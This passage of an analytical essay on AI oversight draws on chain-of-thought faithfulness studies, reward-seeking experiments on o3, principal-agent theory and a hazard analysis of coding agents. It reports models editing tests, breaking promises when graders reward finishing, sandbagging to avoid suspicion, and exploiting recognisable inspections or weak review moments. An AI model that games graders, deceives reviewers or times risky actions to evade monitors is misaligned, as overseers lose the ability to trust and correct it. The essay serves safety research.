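| A Stanford professor favoured this answer | 54% |
| Data attached to the question listed this answer as correct | 70% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 78% |
| Somebody had taken this answer from the key without authorisation | 79% |

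The models' written reasoning mentioned hints that looked improper fairly often, but mentioned ordinary social pressure much less often. Someone who searches that reasoning for signs of cheating may therefore find them, but is likely to miss a model that defers to whoever spoke last.

AI agents at work seldom receive such blunt hints. They infer what people want from the emails, notes and files they read. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) asked 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as whether a county board should vote to resettle Afghan refugees, and included clues to the user's views. The clue appeared either in the user's message or, in the same words, in a tool's output. Some clues stated the user's preference, and others only implied it.

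The researchers checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user. All 15 models recorded this less often when the clue came through a tool, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The share of all answers that a model tailors without a record is

(share that follow the clue) × (1 − share of those with a record)

Suppose a model follows half of the clues, about the average in the study, and records that decision 60% of the time for clues in messages and 20% of the time for clues from tools. It then tailors 20% of its answers without a record when the clues are in messages and 40% when they come from tools. Telling the models that somebody would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

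Asking models to report their own misbehaviour does not work well either. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gave models tools for reporting themselves to AI and human monitors. The models reported about 16% of the cases that warranted a report, and none of the most serious ones. When they reported, they chose the least strict monitor and gave made-up reasons for the choice.

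The strongest models raise a further problem because they can do more reasoning without writing it down, so their written reasoning shows less of how they reach an answer. UK AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without written working. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the previous best model. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed a "substantial decrease" in how well overseers can monitor Astra through its reasoning. Google DeepMind called its Gemini 4 Argon more challenging to monitor than earlier models, though it described the reasoning as still legible and informative.

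A model's written reasoning is still useful for monitoring. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites a METR finding that monitors caught 80% of misconduct on average when they could read a model's reasoning, and 52% when they could not. OpenAI has said that its current reasoning monitor, which was not running during the Hugging Face incident, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is the company's own hypothetical estimate, but it is plausible given METR's figures.

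### Unfaithful explanations and lies

A model's explanation can omit the real cause of its answer without being deceptive, if the omission serves no aim of the model's. Models learn to write explanations largely from human writing, in which people justify answers from the facts of the question and seldom from a hint. The hint may affect a part of the model's calculations that doesn't influence its explanation.

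Using a rough keyword count, Young found that the models mentioned the hint in about 87% of their reasoning texts but in only about 29% of their final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. Young interprets this as systematic suppression, but it is weak evidence that the models were deliberately hiding the hint, because the question asked only for a choice among four options and a short answer leaves out almost all of the reasoning. The gap does show that a user who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

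An overseer who relies on an AI's stated reasons may be equally misled whether the AI omits a reason out of habit or to get approval. Suppose a purchasing manager has an AI agent choose between two suppliers, and a dashboard shows the agent's reasons. While collecting quotes, the agent reads an email in which the manager's boss praises supplier B. It chooses B, and the dashboard lists B's price and delivery time. The agent may have left out the email because its explanations never mention such things, or because leaving it out made approval more likely. The manager sees the same screen either way and believes price decided the matter. A more detailed dashboard would probably add more about price.

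The cause also matters when the manager chooses a remedy. Asking the agent to list every source that influenced its choice might help if it merely omits such influences, but a deceptive agent could leave the email off the list.

### People also misreport their reasons

Human operators do not reliably report their own reasoning. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason. This resembles the hint experiment, and people would not call the shoppers liars. Accident investigators allow for the same weakness when they compare a pilot's account with flight recorder data.

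AI models need special treatment for two reasons. Flight crews have never had to rely on a pilot's ongoing account of his motives to notice that an aircraft is too low, but some monitors of AI agents read little besides the agent's account of its own reasoning. Copies of a model are also likely to leave out the same things, whereas pilots misremember in different ways, so a colleague may spot what one of them missed.

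Another difference is that training lets developers do something close to adjusting a model's brain until its explanations sound right, which nobody can do to a pilot. Developers sometimes do this by accident. Davies and Bearman warn that penalising a model for bad intentions in its written reasoning may teach it to hide the intentions and keep the behaviour. A developer could then see the reasoning improve and wrongly conclude that the conduct had improved too.

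One advantage of models over human witnesses is that people can test their accounts by re-running them, as Anthropic did after the 2026 break-ins. The psychologists needed a crowd of shoppers to discover the effect of position, and could not say which shoppers it had influenced.

### Observability without the component's word

Christoffersen and Woods wanted machines to show what they were doing. Their requirement needs to be stricter if the machine may give a false account of itself.

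First, the overseer needs evidence that the component does not write. For the purchasing agent, this means the suppliers' original quotes and a log of every document the agent opened, kept where the agent cannot change it. From the log, the overseer could see that the agent had read the email, but not whether the email had affected the choice.

Second, the component's explanation should lead to predictions that could turn out to be false. If the agent chose supplier B for its price, it should switch to supplier A when somebody makes B more expensive, and removing the email should make no difference. If the agent chooses B in 18 of 20 runs with the email and in 7 of 20 without it, its explanation left out something important. This does not prove that the email determined the original choice, since the agent sometimes chose B without it, but the manager now knows not to rely on the stated reasons.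 The test can mislead if the agent recognises it as a test.

Predictions also help with actions that nobody can repeat. Observability has always included what the machine will do next, so an agent can list the files it is about to change, and the server can compare that list with the changes it then makes. A deceptive agent may predict everything correctly except the one change it wants to hide. If it leaves that change off the list, the comparison will reveal it, and if it lists the change, a person can object.

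Third, the overseer should check the action before reading the rationale. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research suggesting that a harmless-sounding account can mislead an AI checker. An experiment by Li and colleagues shows that an honest but wrong account can also be persuasive. Three AI models judged another model's analyses of security flaws in computer code. The judges had the code, the reasoning and the correct answer, but did no better than if they had given every analysis the most common grade. In one case, all three accepted a confident explanation of a flaw that did not exist, while a human expert rejected it. The experiment does not establish that the judges would have done better without the explanation, but it does show that a judge can have both an explanation and the right answer and still fail to check the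 explanation correctly. Code reviewers run a similar risk when they start with an agent's description of its own change.

The METR finding suggests that reviewers should still read the reasoning after judging the action. They could record a verdict on the action first, and then let the reasoning make them more suspicious but never less. If a model writes that it is about to hide a change, that is a good reason to stop it, whereas honest and dishonest models can both give an innocent explanation. However, honest explanations also clear up many false alarms, which people following this rule would have to resolve in some other way. That extra work is probably not justified for routine tasks that are easy to undo.

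Directability needs a similar revision. The controllers in Marseille could only call the Germanwings co-pilot, and Lemkin could only ask his agent to stop. People can still steer a model with instructions, which is quick and usually works, but they also need a way to withdraw its access that does not depend on its compliance. They should then confirm from the server's log that it has stopped. Cutting off access is much cruder than the fluent redirection Christoffersen and Woods had in mind, and interrupting an agent halfway through a batch of payments can leave problems for people to fix. Designers therefore need to choose points where an interruption does little damage.

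### Reading a model's internal activity

Software can also inspect the activity inside a model. A language model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers called activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from Anthropic that translates these numbers into English.

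The tool consists of two models that both start as copies of the model under study. The first turns a list of numbers into a description in words. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the numbers. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, so the description has to carry information about them.

The description does not have to be true, because training rewards it for helping the second copy rebuild the numbers, not for being faithful or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues nevertheless found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases in which the model apparently took a situation to be a test but did not say so. The team confirmed these findings by other methods. In a separate exercise, AI investigators with access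 to the tool were better at identifying what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

This comes closer to observation than anything a model writes for a reader, because as far as anyone knows the model does not arrange its activations to make an impression. But a modified copy of the same model translates the activations into English, and it may share the original's blind spots. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* adds that the translations can contain false claims and vary with the part of the network the tool reads. An investigator should therefore treat a striking sentence as a lead and look for the same theme elsewhere. Tools that read internal activity gave only weak evidence in the investigation of the 2026 break-ins.

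Researchers once hoped to explain completely how these networks work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains why Google DeepMind's team moved from that goal to narrower practical problems in 2025. Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. One reason, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is that models now do more of their thinking outside their written reasoning. Lindsey adds that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Anthropic already runs monitors based on translated activity, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

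A translation that reveals an unstated plan can justify stopping an agent, but one that reveals nothing should not justify giving it more access, because nobody yet knows how often the tools miss something. Mickens (2026), in *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security*, argues that safeguards based on a model's language, including some that read activations, can never be completely sound, and that developers will always need isolation that works without them. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on 25 interviews with specialists, who disagreed about whether watching and restricting a model's actions would be enough by itself.

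Developers could also make the new channel unreliable, as they can with written reasoning. If they rewarded a model whenever its translated activity looked harmless, training might change the activity that the tool can read without changing the model's behavior.

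## Models that please their grader and principal-agent theory

A grader is an automated process that scores a model's outputs. A model rewarded for high scores may learn to do what its developers intended, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. For example, a model rewarded for looking harmless may learn only to look harmless. Economists have studied a similar problem among people since the 1970s. Principal-agent theory concerns a person (the principal) who pays someone else (the agent) to act for them but cannot fully see what the agent does. Unlike the theories of joint commitment, it does not require a shared goal. It assumes that agents pursue their own interests, and economists use it to study how the principal can make good work serve those interests.

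### Setting the grader against the user

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of text described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. Such conflicts are rare, and when the grader rewards what the user wants, a reward-seeking model and a well-aligned one behave identically.

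The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI evaluator Apollo Research, therefore created conflicts. They took four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one run of reinforcement learning. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training, so these versions differ from the o3 that OpenAI released. Each was tested in four steps:

1. Generate about 4,600 documents (memos, news articles, academic papers) set in a world where the grader prefers one style of code, and a matching set in which another party prefers the opposite. For example, the grader might like Python's compact way of building a list, while users like ordinary loops.
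2. Train one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. Give both copies programming tasks that do not mention the preferences.
4. Take the rate of compact lists in the copy that believes the grader likes them, and subtract the rate in the other copy.

If the copies used compact lists in 70% and 20% of their programs, the gap in the grader's favour would be 50 percentage points. The researchers measured the gap in log-odds so that they could average over styles that start from different rates. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 73% counts the same as one from 90% to 96%.

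The researchers put the claims in training documents rather than the prompt because a model may disbelieve an odd claim in its prompt or take it for a test. They gave two parties opposite preferences because trials with only one party had misled them. A model that has learned only that the grader likes compact lists may conclude that users like them too, and write them for the users' sake. The parties whose preferences opposed the grader's were users, OpenAI's leadership, and an invented European law, which should have little bearing on how a model writes Python.

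Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, whichever party opposed it. When two other parties conflicted, the gap between how often o3 sided with each changed comparatively little, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to everyone. The rise was clear in some evaluations and doubtful in others, and Højmark and colleagues do not know why.

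Loops and quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but then could not finish its task without that tool. For this test, the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing at any cost and a leadership that demanded honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
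|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise at about the same rate before it had learned anything from the documents, so they do not explain the 87%. Both sets of documents discussed honesty at length, and either set made the early version more honest. The late version became more honest only when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

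In one transcript, which the researchers picked for its clarity, the late version recalled that the leadership objected to broken promises, reasoned that the grader would run tests, and called its own plan "explicit deception" before carrying it out. That description seems accurate because the supervisor's false belief served the model's aim of passing.

The researchers tested the method on models whose leanings they already knew. They had trained three models to please one party each, and the method identified the right party every time on short Python problems. It was less accurate elsewhere for the model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader. The nonprofit Redwood Research supplied two more models, trained on coding tasks until they learned to edit the tests. In the stronger of these, the gap for compact lists averaged 86 points, compared with 33 in the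 unmodified model. In the weaker one it was 15, compared with 2.

The main result still comes from a single training run, and mostly from short tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and found no such effect. Olmo's training may not have produced the tendency, or the documents may not have had their intended effect on the model. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training considerably to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret. There is good evidence that this happened to o3, but whether reinforcement learning generally has this effect is still open.

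### Why varied training might favour the grader

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, December 2026) presents a framework for describing the pressures that make a trait more common during training. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many kinds of task, such as seeking reward.

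A trait can spread even if nobody rewards it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a small simulated learner, whose reward depended only on the quality of its actions. A second trait earned nothing but tended to accompany quality, and it became more common during training. When the researchers made it accompany poor quality, it became rarer. Both changes closely followed the Price equation, which biologists use to describe selection. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's frequency is

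(covariance of the trait with reward) / (average reward)

Suppose that a model thinks about the grader in half of its attempts at a task, and that 60% of those attempts succeed, compared with 50% of the others. Training only on the successful attempts would raise the share that contain such thoughts from 50% to 54.5% in one round. If both success rates stayed the same, the share would reach about 86% after ten rounds, even though no attempt scored higher for containing the thoughts.

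Task variety matters because it reduces the practice each task-specific trick gets. With 1,000 attempts split evenly between two kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind gets 500 tries. With 100 kinds it gets ten, while the habit of asking what the grader checks still gets practice in all 1,000. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, reaches the same conclusion if reward-seeking gives a head start on average and carries over to new tasks at least as well as narrower skills do. According to the post, parts of its model are unrealistic. For example, an AI that gets better at a task in the ordinary way becomes no better at it when it is thinking about reward.

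But the habit of asking what the user wants also carries over from task to task. Varied tasks alone give a model no reason to prefer the grader to the user. To create that preference, training must include tasks where the two differ and siding with the grader earns more reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly treats reward-seeking as one of several motivations that training might favour, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

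### Paying someone you cannot watch

Suppose a firm hires a salesperson. It sees the sales but not how hard the salesperson tries, which economists call hidden action. The salesperson may also know things the firm does not, such as how many customers in the district want the product. That is hidden information. A contract that gets the salesperson to try hard has to meet two conditions:

- The incentive constraint: under the contract, the agent does at least as well by acting as the principal wants as by acting in any other way.
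- The participation constraint: the agent does at least as well by accepting the contract as by taking the best alternative.

Suppose hard work raises a salesperson's chance of making a sale from 30% to 80%, and the salesperson would want €200 to make up for the effort. A bonus of *b* euros per sale meets the incentive constraint if 0.8*b* − 200 is at least 0.3*b*, so *b* must be at least €400. With a €400 bonus, hard work earns an average of €320, or €120 after subtracting the €200 for effort. If another job would leave the salesperson €300 better off, the firm must add €180 in fixed pay. Someone who dislikes risk would want more, because a sale can fall through despite hard work.

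A principal can also inspect. Suppose an agent gains 10 by breaking a rule and loses 40 if caught, keeping the original gain either way. If the chance of detection is *p*, the agent gains 10 − 40*p* on average, so the principal must detect at least 25% of violations to remove the incentive. An inspector who misses half of the violations in the jobs they examine must therefore examine half of all jobs. Doubling the penalty to 80 would cut the required detection rate to 12.5%, which is usually cheaper than hiring inspectors. But an agent with only 5 to lose will break the rule even if it is certain to be caught.

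Deterrence depends on the detection rate the agent expects when it decides whether to break the rule. Suppose the principal inspects 25 jobs in every 100 and never misses a violation, but the agent recognises 20 of those inspections beforehand. Only 5 of the other 80 jobs are inspections, or about 6%. Breaking the rule on one of those 80 jobs is worth 7.5 on average, so the agent follows the rule on the 20 inspections it recognises and breaks it on the rest. A model that recognises tests could defeat an inspection scheme in the same way.

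### Ten hours and two tasks

Stronger incentives can also make matters worse. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed this in 1991 for jobs with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. For example, a teacher might be content to work ten hours a week and not mind how those hours are split between drilling pupils for a test and teaching them to reason. On a fixed salary, the teacher would agree to spend five hours on each.

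The school then pays one euro for each hour's worth of improvement in test scores. The teacher loses nothing by moving an hour from reasoning to drill and earns a euro, so the teacher spends all ten hours on drill. A bonus of one cent would have had the same effect. If pupils benefit in proportion to the hours of drill multiplied by the hours of reasoning, their benefit falls from 25 to 0. Even if the test measures the results of drill perfectly, the school has no measure of reasoning and so cannot pay for it. The school would do better to drop the bonus.

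The result is extreme because the teacher has no preference between the tasks. A teacher who cared about reasoning would give up only some of those hours for a small bonus. Holmström and Milgrom also suggested dividing the work, so that one person does the measurable tasks under strong incentives and another does the rest for a flat wage.

### A coding assistant that edits its tests

Suppose a developer trains a coding assistant as Redwood trained its models, rewarding it whenever its program passes a set of tests, however it does so. The developer also wants the program to work in situations the tests do not cover, but the reward does not depend on that. The assistant learns to open the test file and replace a failing check with one that always passes. It then truthfully reports that all the tests pass.

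| | Cognitive systems engineering | Principal-agent theory |
|---|---|---|
| What an analyst looks for | Overload, poor feedback and goal conflict | Divergent interests and private information |
| Likely diagnosis | The task was long, a bare "fail" gave no clue to the fault, and the assistant could not both finish and leave the tests alone | Reward depends on the tests, and only the assistant knows that it changed them |
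| Typical remedy | Explain failures, mark the test file as off limits, and provide a way to report an impossible task | Keep a second set of tests out of reach, compare files before and after, and stop rewarding the pass alone |
| What would count against the diagnosis | The assistant also edits tests on short, clear tasks that it could solve | The assistant stops as soon as failures come with an explanation |

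Evidence from Redwood's models favours the economic diagnosis. Training them to cheat on tests also made them follow the grader's preferences about lists much more closely. The documents about lists did not mention cheating, and the problems were short. Overload and poor feedback cannot easily explain this change.

Højmark and colleagues cite another case that private information explains better than poor feedback does. An early Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers to a task without authorisation. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". More feedback would not have helped, since the model already knew the answers and was trying to influence what other people would conclude.

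The engineering diagnosis still fits some cases. In Anthropic's security tests, one model gave up a broken task every time investigators offered it a legitimate way to do so. An analyst who assumed divergent interests might have added inspectors without ever checking whether the model had a legitimate way to give up.

Both theories support several of the same remedies. One is to put the tests where the assistant cannot edit them, which gives the assistant reliable feedback and removes a hidden action. Holmström proved in 1979 that any signal that adds information about what the agent did can be used to improve a contract, which is close to an economist's argument for observability. Both theories also predict that an airline will lose some of its safety margin if it measures punctuality closely and barely measures safety.

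They also agree that the assistant needs a way to report an impossible task, but the reward for such a report is easy to set wrong. Suppose a pass earns 1 point and an assistant caught editing tests earns nothing. If the developer catches 30% of these edits, cheating earns 0.7 on average, so an honest report must earn more than that. An assistant with a 60% chance of solving a hard task honestly would then do better to call it impossible. If the developer catches 90% of edits, cheating earns only 0.1 on average. A reward of 0.2 for an honest report is then enough to discourage cheating, and the assistant with a 60% chance would still do better to attempt the task. The reporting option that engineers recommend therefore works much better when combined with the detection that economists recommend.

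### Whether monitoring sours cooperation

The two approaches conflict most clearly over what to tell the agent. Klein and colleagues would explain the purpose of a request, whereas an inspector withholds the details of the next inspection. If a reward-seeking assistant is told which tests matter most, it will learn where it does not need to make an effort, like the fuel-saving copilot.

Whether monitoring helps is harder to settle. The sailors on Hutchins's ship overheard one another all day, which helped them catch mistakes, but watching people in order to penalise them can have the opposite effect. In an experiment that Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld reported in 2006, one player chose how much to do for another, who could first impose a minimum. In the simplest economic model a minimum can only help, but many players did less for a partner who imposed one. Ethan Bernstein found in a study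 published in 2012 that workers in a Chinese phone factory produced more behind a curtain that hid them from managers. When watched, they had been concealing useful shortcuts that departed from the official method.

There is no good reason to expect a model to resent supervision as those players did, but monitoring may do harm in another way. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier research in which training against scheming carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders. The model may have learned to recognize when graders were present rather than to behave well.

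A developer can reduce this problem by keeping some monitors out of training. If a monitor's alarms lower the reward, the model has one more grader to please. This doesn't happen when the monitor only blocks an action or alerts a person, because the model then gets no score to learn from. The separation is never complete, however. Developers who compare several versions of a model and release the one that set off the fewest alarms may have chosen the one best at avoiding them.

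### What a penalty is for a model

In the inspection example, the agent lost 40 if caught. An employee might lose a bonus or a job, but a model has neither, which is also why deterrence works poorly against a model as an insider. The participation constraint has no obvious counterpart either, because a model cannot turn down its training.

*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes how training and deployment select among instances of a model. A training loop runs many instances, carries those whose actions were rewarded into the next round and drops the rest. After release, a customer gives the next job to the instance that finished the last one, and a platform cuts off an instance that breaks a rule. This selection works even if the instances don't care whether they are kept. A fine works on people who want to avoid it, but training works more like breeding, by changing which tendencies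 survive.

Part of the inspection arithmetic still applies to a learner that has no foresight and repeats whatever has earned the highest average reward. It also stops gaining from the violation once detection reaches 25%. But in many training environments the scorer checks only whether the task was finished, so the detection rate for misconduct is zero, regardless of how a person would have judged it.

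An employee who hears that inspections have stopped can start cheating the next day, whereas a model with fixed parameters mostly keeps the tendencies it was trained into, good or bad. The late version of o3 is an exception. It broke 87% of its promises under one belief about the grader and 9% under the other, responding to an expected reward much as the theory's agents do. Principal-agent theory better describes models that are more reward-seeking, and developers can rely on those models less when nobody is grading.

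Economists also usually treat an agent's preferences as stable. Højmark and colleagues instead treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of tasks. The same model might try to satisfy the user in conversation and the grader in programming. A detection rate high enough for one kind of work may therefore be too low for another, and developers would have to measure both.

Principal-agent theory assumes that payment changes what agents do but not what they aim for, and this is the assumption that fits AI models worst. If the school cancels its bonus, the indifferent teacher can go back to spending five hours on each task. A coding assistant trained on test scores may have developed a tendency to favour high scores, which would persist when it works for customers who don't reward them. Poor incentives are therefore more dangerous in training a model than in employing a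 person.

Unlike employers, developers can also try to train an agent that wants what they want. If they succeeded, the assistant would not need bonuses or inspectors to leave the tests alone. But this training has to use graders too. With one technique, inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that a shortcut is acceptable there, so that taking it does not teach the model to go against their wishes. Højmark and colleagues report that this helps only partly and can still have unwanted effects elsewhere.

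Training against misbehaviour may fail for the same reason. A reward-seeking model that loses points for breaking a promise may learn only that this grader penalises broken promises. It will then score well on the next honesty test, just as an honest model would. Højmark and colleagues suggest measuring the grader gap repeatedly during training, because a sudden rise might show that the grader has begun to reward something its developers did not intend. Nobody has yet shown that the measure can give such a warning in time.

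## A hazard analysis of coding agents inside an AI company

A hazard analysis starts from harms that must not happen and works back to the ways a system could produce them. Unlike principal-agent theory, which starts from what each party wants, it lets analysts put off the question of motive, and they may never need to answer it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) applies three such methods to a company that develops advanced AI models and uses them as agents to write its own software. These agents can change the company's code and infrastructure, and possibly the systems that train and evaluate them.

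The company is a composite that Carlucci and colleagues assembled from public documents, such as safety frameworks, risk reports and laws. They had no inside access, so their findings do not establish what any real company does. They count control as lost when people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm. They assume the company already has sensible safeguards, including limits on access, isolated environments for some agents, automated monitoring and human review of code, and look for what could still go wrong.

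### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Two of the three methods rest on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), MIT engineer Nancy Leveson's theory of accidents. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) treats safety as a control problem, and preventing failures as only part of it. A controller, which can be a person or a program, gives orders to a process, receives feedback from it, and acts on a picture of the process's current state. Even if every part works, an accident can happen because the feedback is late, the picture is wrong, or the order does not suit the situation.

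The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a car rental company in Washington State that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device. The device disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When customers took the cars on a ferry, the devices worked as their designers intended and disabled the cars because the ferry was moving. Nobody could drive the cars off, and ferry traffic stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

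Carlucci and colleagues chose not to use older methods such as fault trees because those trace harm to the failure of individual parts. They also did not estimate probabilities, because no catastrophic loss of control has yet happened to base estimates on, and they consider tests of models' tendencies too immature to use instead.

### Missing owners, late orders and slow drift

Fleming introduced STECA (System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) in *Safety-driven early concept analysis and development* (2015), an MIT thesis. Analysts take an early description of how a system should work and look for gaps in who controls what. AI companies publish no such description, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from public sources. They broke it down into 21 control relations, each consisting of a controller, an action, the thing acted on and the feedback. They found about 50 points where the published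 account was incomplete or inconsistent.

Four of the 21 relations have no named controller, including the power to pause or restrict a model when confidence in it drops and the assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, which California law requires. Carlucci and colleagues also found a named officer who may put a model into internal use before its audit is complete, but nobody with the power to withdraw it. This gap may be narrower than they suggest, since the same officer can restrict deployment under another of the 21 relations. A company may also have assigned all these jobs without saying so publicly.

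STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) has four steps:

1. Name the losses that nobody can accept, and the states of the whole system (the hazards) that could lead to them.
2. Draw who controls what, with orders running down and feedback running up.
3. For each order, ask whether a hazard could follow if the controller gives it, fails to give it, gives it too early or too late, or keeps it up for the wrong length of time.
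4. Ask why any of these would happen.

The coding-agent analysis covers, among other commands, the safety team's command to halt an agent. This command can be correct but arrive after the agent has done the damage. An approval procedure may take too long, a warning may sit in a queue or get lost among routine alerts, or other automated systems may already have picked up the agent's output.

According to the public documents, most of them from 2025 and early 2026, humans review a flagged session about 30 minutes after it ends. Suppose an agent acts once every ten seconds and does something harmful an hour before it finishes. Unless an automatic block stops the agent, it takes another 360 actions, and nobody looks at the harmful one for an hour and a half. The remedy Carlucci and colleagues derive is to slow the agent down or hold back its output until oversight can keep up.

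FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method) is the work of Erik Hollnagel, the co-founder of cognitive systems engineering. With it, analysts map everyday activities, trace how the output of each affects the others, and ask what happens when several of them vary at once, each within acceptable limits. Carlucci and colleagues used six activities. A developer assigns work to the agent, the agent writes code, reviewers and automated tests decide whether to accept it, and monitors examine the agent's sessions. In the background, some staff supply the computing infrastructure and others set the rules. The analysis produced four patterns:

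- Safeguards loosen together. Exceptions to permissions pile up, staff remove alarms that never caught anything, and review rules stay the same while the amount of code grows.
- A new model replaces the old one overnight, but the monitors and review rules still suit the old one.
- The agent's code, tests and documentation gradually become the standard by which people and tools judge its later code.
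- Reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code, and check that the two agree instead of judging the code independently. Carlucci and colleagues call this rationale-anchored review.

FRAM is meant for studying work as people actually do it, but the researchers had only descriptions of how the work should go. The four patterns are therefore plausible hypotheses. Only a particular company has the data needed to find out whether its safeguards are drifting or how strongly explanations sway its reviewers.

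### The same change from two agents

Suppose a developer asks an agent to speed up an internal tool that produces financial reports. The agent removes a permission check and says that an earlier step already makes the same check. But the earlier step covers employees' accounts and not those of automated programs, which can now read reports they should not see.

An honest agent could produce this result as follows:

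1. The agent believes that the check is redundant and says so.
2. The developer sees that the tool runs faster and submits the code and the explanation together.
3. The reviewer reads the explanation, looks for the earlier check, finds it and approves the change.
4. The monitors examine sessions only after they end, so their warning, if there is one, may come after the approval.
5. The change becomes part of the company's code, where the agent may later take it as a model of how to handle permissions.

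Carlucci and colleagues stress that a reviewer can miss the problem without being in a hurry. A careful reviewer who starts from the agent's explanation will look for evidence of whether an earlier check exists, but may not ask whether that check covers every account. Even a faithful explanation would not help much, because the agent's real reasons are wrong.

Now suppose the agent has a stable tendency to get its changes accepted, perhaps because training rewarded acceptance. It has worked out that the earlier check does not cover automated programs, and it writes the same explanation, word for word. The developer, the reviewer and the monitors act exactly as before. For this one change, an analyst would draw the same diagram, with the same six activities and connections.

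The two agents differ once they have made many changes.

| | Honest agent | Agent that writes to persuade |
|---|---|---|
| What the explanation contains | What the agent takes to be true | Whatever is most likely to win approval |
| Which changes get the most convincing explanations | Probably those the agent understands best | Those that most need defending |
| When risky changes arrive | When the work calls for them | When review is weakest, if the agent can tell |
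| What a rejection leads to | Better code | Better code or a better explanation |

An invented example illustrates how much the second row matters. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of faulty changes when the explanation is plain and 50% when it is convincing. If 30% of an honest agent's faulty changes happen to have a convincing explanation, reviewers catch 71% of its faulty changes overall (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5). If an agent writes a convincing explanation for every faulty change, reviewers catch only 50%, even though they are just as careful and the safeguards are the same.

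The third row requires a connection that the published diagram lacks. In that diagram, the agent receives its task, the existing code, its instructions and permissions, and the developer's approvals, but nothing from the review rules or the monitors. Yet according to the description that Carlucci and colleagues compiled for STECA, coding agents can inspect the documentation and code of their own safeguards. Leaving the connection out does no harm if the agent is honest, since it would have little use for this information, but the connection may be the most important one in the diagram if the agent writes to persuade.

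If judging the code before reading the explanation brings reviewers back to catching 80% of faulty changes, it does so whether the agent is honest or deceptive, and the company doesn't need to know which kind it has. A FRAM analysis can therefore uncover a weakness that a deceptive agent would exploit, even though the analysts were thinking only of honest ones. Whether other fixes help depends on the agent. For example, training it to write clearer explanations would help reviewers if it is honest, but would make it better at misleading them if it is deceptive.

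### The assumption that everyone is doing their best

The central limit, which Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge, is that FRAM assumes variation comes from people and systems "doing their best under imperfect conditions". An agent that adapted its behaviour to evade monitoring would violate this assumption, which is half of the cooperation assumption, stated as a condition for using the method. The four patterns they identify remain valid because none requires a scheming agent, but the analysis does not cover an agent that optimises against the checks.

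The assumption matters because FRAM explains accidents as coincidences. Suppose that reviewers are rushed for 10% of changes, the monitors' warning would come too late for 20%, and the developer approves without reading for 25%. If these conditions are independent, all three hold for 0.5% of changes, or one in 200. An honest agent's mistakes would coincide with them only by chance, at about that rate. A company that merges 4,000 changes a month would have about 20 such moments, and a misaligned agent that could recognise them could save its risky changes for them. The pattern in which safeguards loosen together implies that the conditions are not independent, so these moments are probably more common than this, which would make accidents more likely with an honest agent and give a misaligned one more opportunities.

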